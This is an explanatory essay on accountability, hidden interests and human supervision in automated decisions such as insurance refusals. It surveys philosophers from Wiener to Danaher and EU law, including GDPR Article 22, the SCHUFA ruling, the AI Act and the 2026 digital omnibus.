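# Hidden interests and accountability when automated decisions run without human supervision

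## What the worry is and where it came from

In automated decision-making, software uses stored rules or a trained model to decide something about a person or case, either formally or in practice. Tax offices, banks, insurers and welfare agencies rely on it, and often no employee looks at a case before the decision letter goes out. For as long as computers have existed, critics have feared that removing the person who supervised a decision gives control to parties whom citizens cannot see and leaves nobody to answer for the result.

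Many people can influence a single automated decision. For example, a stroke patient's doctor might ask a health insurer to pay for three more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. Software compares the request with the patient's records, scores how much the patient needs the stay, and approves or refuses the request within seconds.

A legislature wrote the rule on what the insurer must cover, probably using a phrase such as "medically necessary" that somebody later had to turn into numbers. The insurer is the deployer, meaning the agency or company that uses a system to decide cases. It chose what to automate and how much to spend on rehabilitation. A supplier wrote the software. Suppliers are companies that build, sell or run all or part of a system for a deployer. This one may have licensed a general-purpose model from a larger AI company, whose staff did not have stroke patients in mind when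 they trained it. Hospitals provided the old records from which the software learned what a normal recovery looks like, so it also reflects the habits of thousands of doctors. Somebody may also be paying for influence, such as a chain of clinics with a stake in where patients go, or the insurer itself, through a fee that rises with every refusal.

Whoever sets an automated system's decision threshold decides thousands of cases without reviewing them individually. The threshold is the score at which the system treats a case differently, for example by approving it or sending it for review. If the insurer raises the threshold from 60 to 70, the software refuses a stay to every patient who scores 65, which it would have approved before the change. The change also alters the system's error profile, meaning how its mistakes divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and among groups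 of people.

Human supervision, as used here, requires a person with the authority, time and information to check, change or stop an automated decision. A nurse who signs four hundred refusals a day without seeing how the software scored them is not supervising those decisions. Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the score because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong.

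In everyday use, accountability can mean little more than behaving well. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Each part of this relation can fail on its own. The stroke patient may not know which company to name; a regulator may know the company but lack the power to make it disclose the threshold; a court may hear the full explanation but have no penalty to impose. Compensation alone does not fix these failures, because an insurer can settle a claim without anyone explaining why the software refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility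 with liability, the question of who must legally pay for a harm.

### The governing machine

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, about the new book *Cybernetics*. The book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the article among the first reactions to the book in the general press and notes that France did not yet have a computer.

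Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, which would collect information on production, markets and opinion and work out the most favourable policy. He drew on game theory, the mathematics of how players choose strategies when the outcome also depends on what others may do. If politics is a game of this kind, a state with such a machine becomes the best-informed player in every game. It can make everyone else choose between quick ruin and cooperation with its plan, without needing violence.

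Dubarle doubted that this would come soon, because people change the rules of the human game as they react to its results. He pointed to the pollsters' failure in that year's American presidential election. He thought prediction could hold steady only if most players remained unaware enough for better-informed players to exploit them, or if they willingly left their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Less than two years later, as Triclot recounts, Dubarle was more doubtful still, writing that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

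Wiener (1950) took up Dubarle's article in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw a different danger. In the revised edition of 1954, he quotes Dubarle at length, then calls the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He fears that one person, or "a block of human beings", could use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. His translation slightly narrows Dubarle's point. The French text, which the anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprints in *Règne machinal* (2021), describes informed players exploiting the unaware masses, while Wiener's English has one skilled player. The plural is closer to the present-day fear of a group at work behind the software.

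Wiener also described how the public would let this happen, by admiring the skill of machine-made decisions without asking much about the motives and principles behind them. He advised against letting any machine decide our conduct until we have examined the laws of its action and know that it will act on principles we accept. Machines that learn worried him more, because nothing ensures that they will decide as we would have. He wanted people to inspect machines before use and continue to accept responsibility afterwards, but he did not ask for a person to check each decision. The controllers he described were not especially secret. He thought that both sides in the Cold War already ran a sort of governing machine, by which he meant a mechanical technique in the hands of a machine-like group of policy makers.

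### Systems without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, feared nearly the opposite, that nobody would be in control. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) explains how an institution could lose control. Teams of programmers build a huge system over many years, adding one technique to another until it works. By the time it comes into use, most of them have left, and no person or small team can explain it any longer. Decisions then rest on "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly". The rules also become nearly impossible to change, because anyone who alters a system without understanding it will probably break it. His examples were military and included the software that selected targets in Vietnam.

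Weizenbaum contrasted these patchworks with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, someone who rejects one of Mathlab's results is disputing a stated mathematical theory and can argue the point, whereas a patchwork has no stated theory to dispute. Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to end discussions by saying "it is written", but a son could at least read what was written, imagine a human author and disagree with that author's values. He wrote that the Pentagon's systems had "in a very real sense no authors", and concluded that responsibility had therefore evaporated.

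Weizenbaum widened the argument in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and may even reach correct ones. But he holds that nobody should give them the task, because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection is to the grounds for the decisions, so a more accurate program would not answer it.

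Weizenbaum's own article shows why it goes too far to say that responsibility has evaporated. Towards the end, he insists that computer scientists are responsible for what they do, and that technology's power to dictate events is a dream from which people must wake. People chose to order the targeting software and to act on its output, and those choices can still be questioned even if no one can reconstruct the program's rules.

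His student Ronni Rosenberg made the idea of incomprehensibility more exact. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) treats it as a relation between a system and a person with some purpose, not a property of the system alone. An airline's booking system can be clear to the clerks who use it but opaque to the analysts who have to modify it. Similarly, the stroke patient needs to know the reason for the insurer's refusal and the threshold that produced it, but doesn't need the software's source code. Somebody may be able to explain a system well enough for an appeal even if nobody fully understands it.

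The suspicion that people were hiding behind the machine was expressed most plainly in France. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for senior civil servants, wrote in *Le Monde* in October 1980 about the growth of computerised files, when the average French citizen already appeared in two hundred of them. He observed in the column, which Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint, that human beings always devise the questions that computers answer, and that concealing them behind the irresponsibility of a machine simply meant abandoning freedom.

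By 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had traced such complaints to four barriers to accountability in computing. One is what she called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that a harm can't be attributed to any one of them, as in the stroke patient's case. Another is bugs, because developers who regard errors as unavoidable in software need not regard any given error as their fault. A third is blaming the computer, as a call-centre worker does by telling the patient that "the system" refused. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim the rights of an owner over their product but disclaim responsibility for what it does, often in licence terms that the customer accepts with a click.

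A patient could run into all of Nissenbaum's barriers even if the insurer and its supplier were honest, so the absence of anyone to blame is weak evidence that someone is hiding. Unlike the vanished authors Weizenbaum described, these barriers are habits and contracts that people could change, and Nissenbaum proposed ways to reverse the trend.

### The worry as four premises

The present-day worry joins Wiener's concern about who uses the machine to Weizenbaum's and Nissenbaum's concern about who answers for it, and adds secrecy. It rests on four premises:

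1. Discretion moves when an agency automates a decision; it does not disappear. The room for judgement that an official once had passes to whoever writes the rules, chooses the data and sets the thresholds.
2. Some of that discretion may pass to undisclosed interests. An undisclosed interest is a party that gains from how a system decides and whose identity, role or payment the people affected cannot see.
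3. Such a party can steer outcomes, changing enough decisions in its own favour to repay the effort. Where it bends a public decision process to serve a private interest, the result is capture.
4. No public body can then question that party, so the relation between actor and forum never begins.

Economists would call much of this a principal-agent problem, the risk that someone acting on another's behalf pursues their own interest because the other cannot watch them. Here the problem arises at three levels. Citizens cannot watch the agency closely, the agency may see little of its supplier's work, and the supplier may know little about how another company trained the underlying model.

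Each premise can fail separately, with different consequences. If discretion moves only to named companies, the remaining problem is the familiar one of holding known institutions accountable. If a hidden party exists but cannot change outcomes, its involvement is a scandal but harms few people. If it can change outcomes but an auditor can demand its contracts and payments, it is safe only until an auditor asks for them. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom spell this out, that the human supervisor was some obstacle to hidden influence. If an official would have signed the same refusals, to the benefit of the same hidden party, then removing that official takes away no protection.

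The early writers offer arguments about all of this but very little evidence. Wiener was discussing a machine that did not exist, and Weizenbaum's article reports no case in which a hidden party altered an automated decision.

### What "unknown" can mean

People who say that unknown interests control a system may mean any of three things. The first is a secret party whose involvement no outsider suspects. The second is a known party with a secret role, as when an insurer names its supplier on its website but doesn't disclose the clause that ties the supplier's fee to refusals. The third is influence so spread out that no one could be named, as when an outcome results from thousands of old medical records and the small choices of programmers who never met.

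Suppose refusals of rehabilitation double among stroke patients over eighty. The cause could be a secret sponsor, the fee clause, or the old records, if doctors used to send elderly patients home early because there were too few beds. The refusal figures alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

An investigator has to find a secret party through payment records, a witness, or traces of tampering in the software or its training data. When the party is known, the useful evidence is the contract, the threshold and the correspondence about both, which a court or regulator may be able to demand. Diffuse influence has no hidden party to identify, so investigators have to test outcomes, for example by running the same case through the system with only the patient's age changed, and trace how the result shifts when engineers alter the data. Disclosure rules would do little about this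 kind of influence, and clean accounts would not show that the system treats people fairly.

There are roughly four positions on this worry. Some hold that a person must stay in charge of each decision, because only someone who sees the case can notice that something is wrong and answer for the result. Others think that the designers, suppliers and buyers of a system control it whether or not anybody reviews its output, and want them to be scrutinised. A third camp expects automation to weaken interest groups, since software that applies one recorded rule to everyone leaves less room for favours than officials do. The most alarmed fear that AI capable enough to run institutions could serve a small, hidden group or pursue goals that no one chose.

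## The case for keeping a person in charge of each decision

When an insurer's nurse refuses to approve a hospital stay, the patient can argue with her. He might point out that the hospital recorded him as able to climb stairs when his daughter had carried him up them, and the nurse might look again and approve the stay. If she won't listen, he can name her in a complaint. A court can call her to explain the refusal, and the insurer can dismiss her if the explanation is bad enough. Those who want a person in charge of every decision think these ordinary exchanges connect citizens to those who hold power over them.

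A language model can now read a patient's letter and change its answer, so a decision can be open to persuasion without a person in charge. But a court cannot usefully put a model under oath, and withdrawing the model from service does not punish anyone.

Keeping a person in charge of each decision can also make it harder for an organization to serve a hidden interest. An insurer that wanted to secretly double its refusals would need hundreds of nurses to go along with it, and any of them could object, leak the instruction or quietly ignore it. If software makes the decisions, the insurer needs only one employee to change a threshold. But the protection nurses provide depends on their noticing the change, and a new guideline on what counts as "medically necessary" might look routine to each of them.

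### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

The legal philosopher John Danaher makes the best-known philosophical argument for this position in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), although he ends up doubting the remedy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in it can do. The term does not imply a takeover by machines, and an algocracy may even keep its human supervisors.

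Danaher models the argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If public questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better than others at finding the better ones, then decisions seem more legitimate when those people make them. Estlund resists this conclusion because legitimacy also requires reasons that the people subject to a decision can understand. Danaher replaces the experts with software, which officials adopt because it is faster and more accurate than they are, and the same objection applies.

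Legitimacy here is what a public body needs in order to have a right to coerce people. Some philosophers judge it by results and others by how a procedure treats people, and Danaher thinks that both matter. If only results counted, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure counted, a respectful process that kept producing terrible decisions would be beyond criticism. His argument then takes three steps:

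1. A legitimate way of making decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the room for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. Software there assigns each item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products lie side by side. Workers are physically present and know the purpose of the arrangement, but they cannot find anything without an algorithm to plot their route. He fears that public decision-making systems could likewise start simple and gradually become too complex for anyone to follow.

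He thinks citizens need to know more than a system's general purpose, such as catching likely tax evaders. Treating people as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though not every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to building software that would allow this. Trade-secret law and official secrecy protect many systems. Machine-learning programs work out their own rules from data, often in a form their programmers cannot interpret. And each new program runs on top of others that different teams wrote, so the result depends on how they all interact, much as in the patchworks that worried Weizenbaum.

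Danaher distinguishes two concerns about algocracy. Hiddenness is the concern that organisations collect and use personal data covertly, which he treats as a matter of privacy. Opacity is the concern that the grounds for a decision are beyond human understanding. His argument rests on opacity, with secrecy mainly relevant as one of its causes. Algocracy would therefore threaten legitimacy even if every party behind the software were known and honest.

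He considers whether the real threat comes from the elite that designs and commissions the software. This looks right to him at first, but he answers that even the makers may stop understanding their systems. If they do remain in control, that is not reassuring, because citizens have only exchanged rule by algorithms (algocracy) for rule by a knowledgeable elite (epistocracy).

The second step of the argument is stronger for a trained model with millions of internal values than for a program that applies a published formula to a housing benefit claim. The program may be easier to follow than the official it replaced, and a citizen can check its result with a calculator.

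### Danaher's doubts about the remedies

Danaher looks for ways to preserve human participation without making governments stop using these systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find patterns across financial records that an inspector would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although he notes that programmers can build their own biases into the code.

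Human review is the obvious remedy, but he has two doubts about it. First, a reviewer cannot check reasoning that no human can follow. A law could permit only interpretable systems, but this might make them less accurate, the companies and agencies that benefit from opaque systems would resist it, and it would be hard to impose once those systems were in place. Second, even if the law succeeded, few citizens could assess an interpretable system without experts to explain it, and neither they nor the courts would feel confident enough to contradict those experts, so review would hand power to a new elite.

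Danaher then considers three remedies that would strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or implants might improve human reasoning, but a modest improvement would not help anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points. Citizens could turn cameras and recorders on officials (sousveillance), but recordings do not explain an algorithm. Each citizen could also have a personal AI assistant to interpret the systems that affect them. Danaher objects that somebody else would have to build the assistant, and that large organisations would still hold most of the data. He adds a discouraging example from chess, where the strongest human players did not make the best partners for computers because they second-guessed the machine too often. Commercial chatbots can now act as such assistants, and his objection that somebody else has to build them still applies.

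He tentatively concludes that a legal right to review might work if combined with some enhancement of the people who use it. He thinks the law would be relatively easy to change, but he is much less sure that the enhancement would arrive in time. Supporters of human decisions can use his account of the problem, but he gives them little reason for confidence in the usual solution.

### The responsibility gap

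Danaher asks what gives a system the right to decide; Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), had asked who is to blame when one goes wrong. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is unfair when a machine keeps learning, because they are in principle unable to predict its behaviour and cannot be blamed for what they could neither foresee nor control. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the less direct control people have over a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

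Matthias's responsibility gap, unlike Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, would exist even if one engineer had built the whole system alone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons that the machine can't be held responsible either, because being responsible means being open to punishment, and nobody can punish a machine.

Having a person make the final decision seems to close the responsibility gap because that person is then responsible for it. The nurse does not need to predict what the software will recommend, because she can read the recommendation alongside the patient's file and reject it. If she signs a bad refusal, she knew what she was doing and could have done otherwise.

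That holds only if the nurse has real knowledge and control. If she can't tell why the software scored a patient at 58, she is hardly better placed than the manufacturer, and her signature may give the public someone to blame without giving anyone control. We need experiments to learn whether reviewers catch the machine's errors, since philosophers cannot settle that from first principles.

The responsibility gap is also smaller than it seems. An insurer may be unable to predict which of its system's refusals will be wrong, but still know from testing that about one in twenty will be. If it uses the system anyway, a regulator can ask it to justify that choice. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not depend on whether anyone deserves moral blame for a particular refusal. Legislatures can also make companies pay for harm without proof of fault, as they have long done for defective products.

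### How European law adopted the idea

France legislated first, with a 1978 data protection act that barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile and barred other bodies from relying on such a profile alone. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of this rule to all member states. Its Article 15, which Danaher quotes as an existing form of human review, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of data about matters such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

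Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in 2018. It covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may automate such a decision only when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to health data, so the stroke patient's insurer would generally need either his explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

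The law therefore requires less than the philosophical position does. When one of the exceptions applies, software can refuse the patient on its own, and a person has to look at the case only if the patient asks.

The scope of Article 22 also depends on the meaning of "solely". If an employee's signature were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, any company could avoid the rule by hiring someone to sign. European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result. A harder case arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

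The Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

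The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also worried that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not use the rules on automated decisions against SCHUFA, which had the relevant information, and the bank probably could not explain a score it had bought. They added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a person does not have to invoke it first.

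This could let the stroke patient challenge an outside supplier. If the insurer buys the supplier's scores and its nurses nearly always follow them, the supplier may be making the decision in law, no matter who signs the letter. The ruling applies to the party whose output settles the case, even if another party formally makes the decision. This is useful against a known company whose role is hidden. It does less to expose a party that nobody suspects, because the patient must know where the score came from before he can complain about it. The ruling also doesn't specify how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it.

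### What the AI Act requires of a supervisor

While Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the product. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include some that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others that Annex III lists by purpose, in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

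The design must allow a supervisor to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. The supervisor must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. Supervisors should remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

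These duties cover authority and information, which are most of what human supervision requires. But neither article limits how many cases a supervisor may handle in an hour, so the nurse with four hundred refusals a day could have excellent training and a stop button but too little time to review each case. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each decision. It accepts either a human "in the loop", who must give the command before the system acts, or a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can override it. Danaher borrows these terms from the debate on military drones.

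The list of purposes also has gaps. The 2024 text covers the pricing of private health insurance and public authorities' decisions on healthcare services, but it does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two bills, both known as the digital omnibus, to simplify the EU's digital laws. The one on AI is now law. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June.

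It affects Article 14 mainly by delaying it. The rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, links the postponement to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

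The duties themselves seem to have survived. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the law's main provisions as intact, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight obligations for Annex III systems are unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly buy time. This outcome could disappoint both critics who wanted a lighter law and supporters who wanted to keep the old dates.

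The second bill would amend the GDPR, and its substance is disputed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. That version would also loosen the contract exception by letting a company call automation necessary even where an employee could have made the same decision. This second change may matter more in practice, because an insurer that could employ nurses to review requests would struggle to justify replacing them under a strict reading of "necessary", but not under the looser wording.

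National governments resisted part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A leaked June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restates the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but appears to keep the looser test for contracts. It adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. In Parliament, a draft report from the same month largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

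The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with Parliament can begin only once Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). On 7 December the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused work on the bill because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, as the court read it in the SCHUFA case, and Article 14 does not yet bind anyone.

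### Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined four possible justifications for such a right and found that none of them supports it in general.

Huq considered four arguments for a general right to a human decision and did not think any of them justified it. The first is accuracy, but in many tasks a well-made program makes fewer mistakes than people do, so a right to a human decision could mean a right to a worse one. The second is that people have an interest in taking part and in receiving reasons. Human institutions often offer little of either, and an agency can let people correct their data or contest a result without having an official decide every case. The third is that the state should treat people as individuals, but officials also judge people by type and past experience. The fourth is that machine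 decisions may harm others besides the person concerned. Huq proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

His objection also counts against Danaher's argument. If opacity undermines legitimacy, it undermines the legitimacy of human judgement too, because nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and the reasons a judge writes down may not be the ones that decided the case.

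The best reply is that the right protects answerability rather than accuracy, and that a citizen can have a claim to answerability even when the machine is more often correct. A judge's written reasons may be incomplete, but the judge has to stand by them, and a higher court can reverse the ruling because of them. Calibration offers nothing comparable. Suppose the insurer's scores are well calibrated, so that about 65 of every 100 patients who score 65 would benefit from a longer stay. If the insurer raises the threshold from 60 to 70 to save money, the scores remain just as well calibrated, but all the patients who score 65 lose the longer stay. A right that covered only the quality of the scores would give them no way to question the change.

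The reply shows that someone must answer for the decision, but it shows less convincingly that each case needs such a person. A nurse who hears each patient could catch the mistaken note about the stairs before it did any harm, whereas a right of appeal helps only those who are well enough to use it. But she did not set the threshold. The employee who raised it can also be identified, and can explain far better why refusals went up. The nurse might account honestly in court for every refusal she signed and still know nothing about a clause that pays the supplier for each one.

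## The case that control lies with designers, suppliers and buyers

Suppose the insurer's nurse has time to read every file and overturns a refusal whenever she thinks the software is wrong. She still works with a definition of "medically necessary" that someone else turned into numbers, and with scores from a model she had no part in choosing. Several legal scholars and political scientists conclude from situations like hers that the people who design, sell and buy the systems hold the power over automated decisions, and that the end of the process is the wrong place for a supervisor.

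### From case officers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how power moved in this way at two large Dutch agencies. Officials at one of them, which awarded student grants, once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

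The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first for jobs such as storing records and printing letters. But to automate one step it had to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed, although they were still formally responsible for each assessment. After a new law in 1986, employees typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

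The other agency collected speeding fines. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why a driver had broken the limit. Under the system that followed, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion now belongs to the designers, lawyers and IT specialists who decide what a vague term will mean and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the grants software interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court did not accept. Bovens and Zouridis report no secret plan behind the change. Politicians approved the new laws and the spending on computers, but nobody openly debated whether the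 change as a whole was desirable.

They don't miss the old system's favouritism, since a decision made by software doesn't depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car. They also cite research on comparable agencies, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the task and officials relied on it too heavily. A half-automated office, where a person approves the computer's proposals, may therefore be the worst arrangement, and adding a person at the end may not make a system safer.

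The remedies Bovens and Zouridis propose mostly concern the design stage. Parliament would review how an agency planned to turn a new law into software, auditors would inspect the finished systems, and agencies would publish their decision trees online. Hardship clauses would help people whose circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee. But Bovens and Zouridis accept that in a large welfare state, officials can no longer account for every individual case.

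### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Programmers can change the law even when they only want to carry it out. In *Technological Due Process*, the American legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008) argues that programmers routinely alter rules when they translate them into code. An American agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish a draft and invite comments, and one that takes away a person's benefits has to give notice and a chance to be heard. Citron objects that software makes rules and decides cases at once, without the safeguards required for either.

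Her most detailed example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that had no basis in law. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to a Colorado statute. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. A newspaper reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the error was not corrected until March 2007.

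Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions throughout this period. Citron attributes the failure of such reviews to automation bias, but her own evidence suggests that some caseworkers knew the system was wrong. They entered fictitious data to get around its errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for these workarounds. These caseworkers could help individual applicants, which is a reason to keep people involved, but they could not change the rule that would refuse the next applicant.

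It's hard to see who would have wanted these errors. Some favoured applicants, such as a rule that let college students claim food stamps while working fewer hours than federal law required, and the federal government pursued Colorado for more than ten million dollars in overpaid food stamps. Citron and the legal scholar Ryan Calo later wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers put wrong rules into benefits systems more often through mistake or inattention than on purpose. Colorado is therefore good evidence that programmers can make policy, though it is poor evidence that anyone uses them to serve a hidden interest. Still, Citron warns that less dramatic distortions would be more likely to stay hidden, and somebody who wanted to add a favourable rule would presumably choose one that was hard to notice.

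Technical staff can also influence policy before anyone writes code. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. More recently, according to the Stanford legal scholar Daniel Ho, one American state agency has claimed that its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If that is true, no programmer chose how to interpret those rules, and questions should go to whoever decided to rely on the result.

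### Buying a system and the policies inside it

Governments mostly buy AI tools instead of building them, as Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, a study of American cities. The study cites a US senator's 2023 statement that more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors.

Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that an agency that buys an automated decision tool also adopts the value choices built into it, usually without knowing what they are. The supplier has already decided what the software should predict, which data it should learn from, and whether wrongful refusals are worse than wrongful approvals. If officials made these choices in a regulation, they would normally have to justify them and hear objections. But American law treats the purchase as a contract, which is exempt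 from public comment. Procurement rules cover matters such as price and fair competition, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the outcome. According to *Want accountable AI in government?* (Tech Policy Press), some purchases may escape even ordinary bidding.

Some of these choices look purely technical. A designer who wants to predict whether offenders will commit another crime has no record of crimes that police never detected, so they have the software predict new arrests instead. Arrests also depend on where police patrol, so the software will overstate the risk for people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

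In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because software had flagged their sales as likely fraud. The signs included large purchases within minutes of each other and totals in whole dollars. A reporter found ordinary reasons for both. Many customers had no car and came in groups of two or three, and they stocked up on halal meat, which they ordered by the dollar instead of by weight. The software applied one standard of normal shopping to everybody. In Mulligan and Bamberger's view, choosing between one model for all shoppers and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

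Their main example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Wisconsin judges saw its scores when sentencing offenders. Eric Loomis, a defendant, challenged this, partly because the program took gender into account, but the courts could not establish how it did so. In 2017 the federal government's lawyers conceded that using gender in such scores raised "a serious constitutional question". But they advised against a hearing by the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the use of gender, and conclude that the state left it to Northpointe.

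A judge has more authority and independence than almost any other supervisor, and can take time over a case. Yet the Wisconsin judges could not tell how the score in front of them depended on a defendant's gender. The program's maker and buyer, however, were both known.

Agencies often cannot disclose information about their algorithms because they never received it. In a study that Mulligan and Bamberger describe, the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six programs to forty-two agencies in twenty-three states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, provided both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the others did not have such information. Some cities withheld records, arguing that people might learn to cheat the system. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg think this justification holds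 less often than agencies suppose.

### What each company can see

Northpointe built COMPAS and Wisconsin used it, so anyone asking who was responsible could start with those two. Many AI products now depend on a longer chain of companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that these companies typically pass data to one another over the internet while each keeps control of its own component.

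The chain behind the insurer's refusal of the stroke patient might begin with an AI company that trains a general-purpose model. The company knows how it trained the model and can change the model for all its customers at once, but it may not know that one of them uses it to assess stroke patients. The insurer's supplier sends the patient's records to this model and turns the answer into a score. The supplier can rewrite its instructions to the model but cannot inspect the model itself. The insurer sets the threshold and sees how many patients it refuses. It may know its supplier well without knowing which AI company the supplier uses, and the nurse sees only the score and the patient's file.

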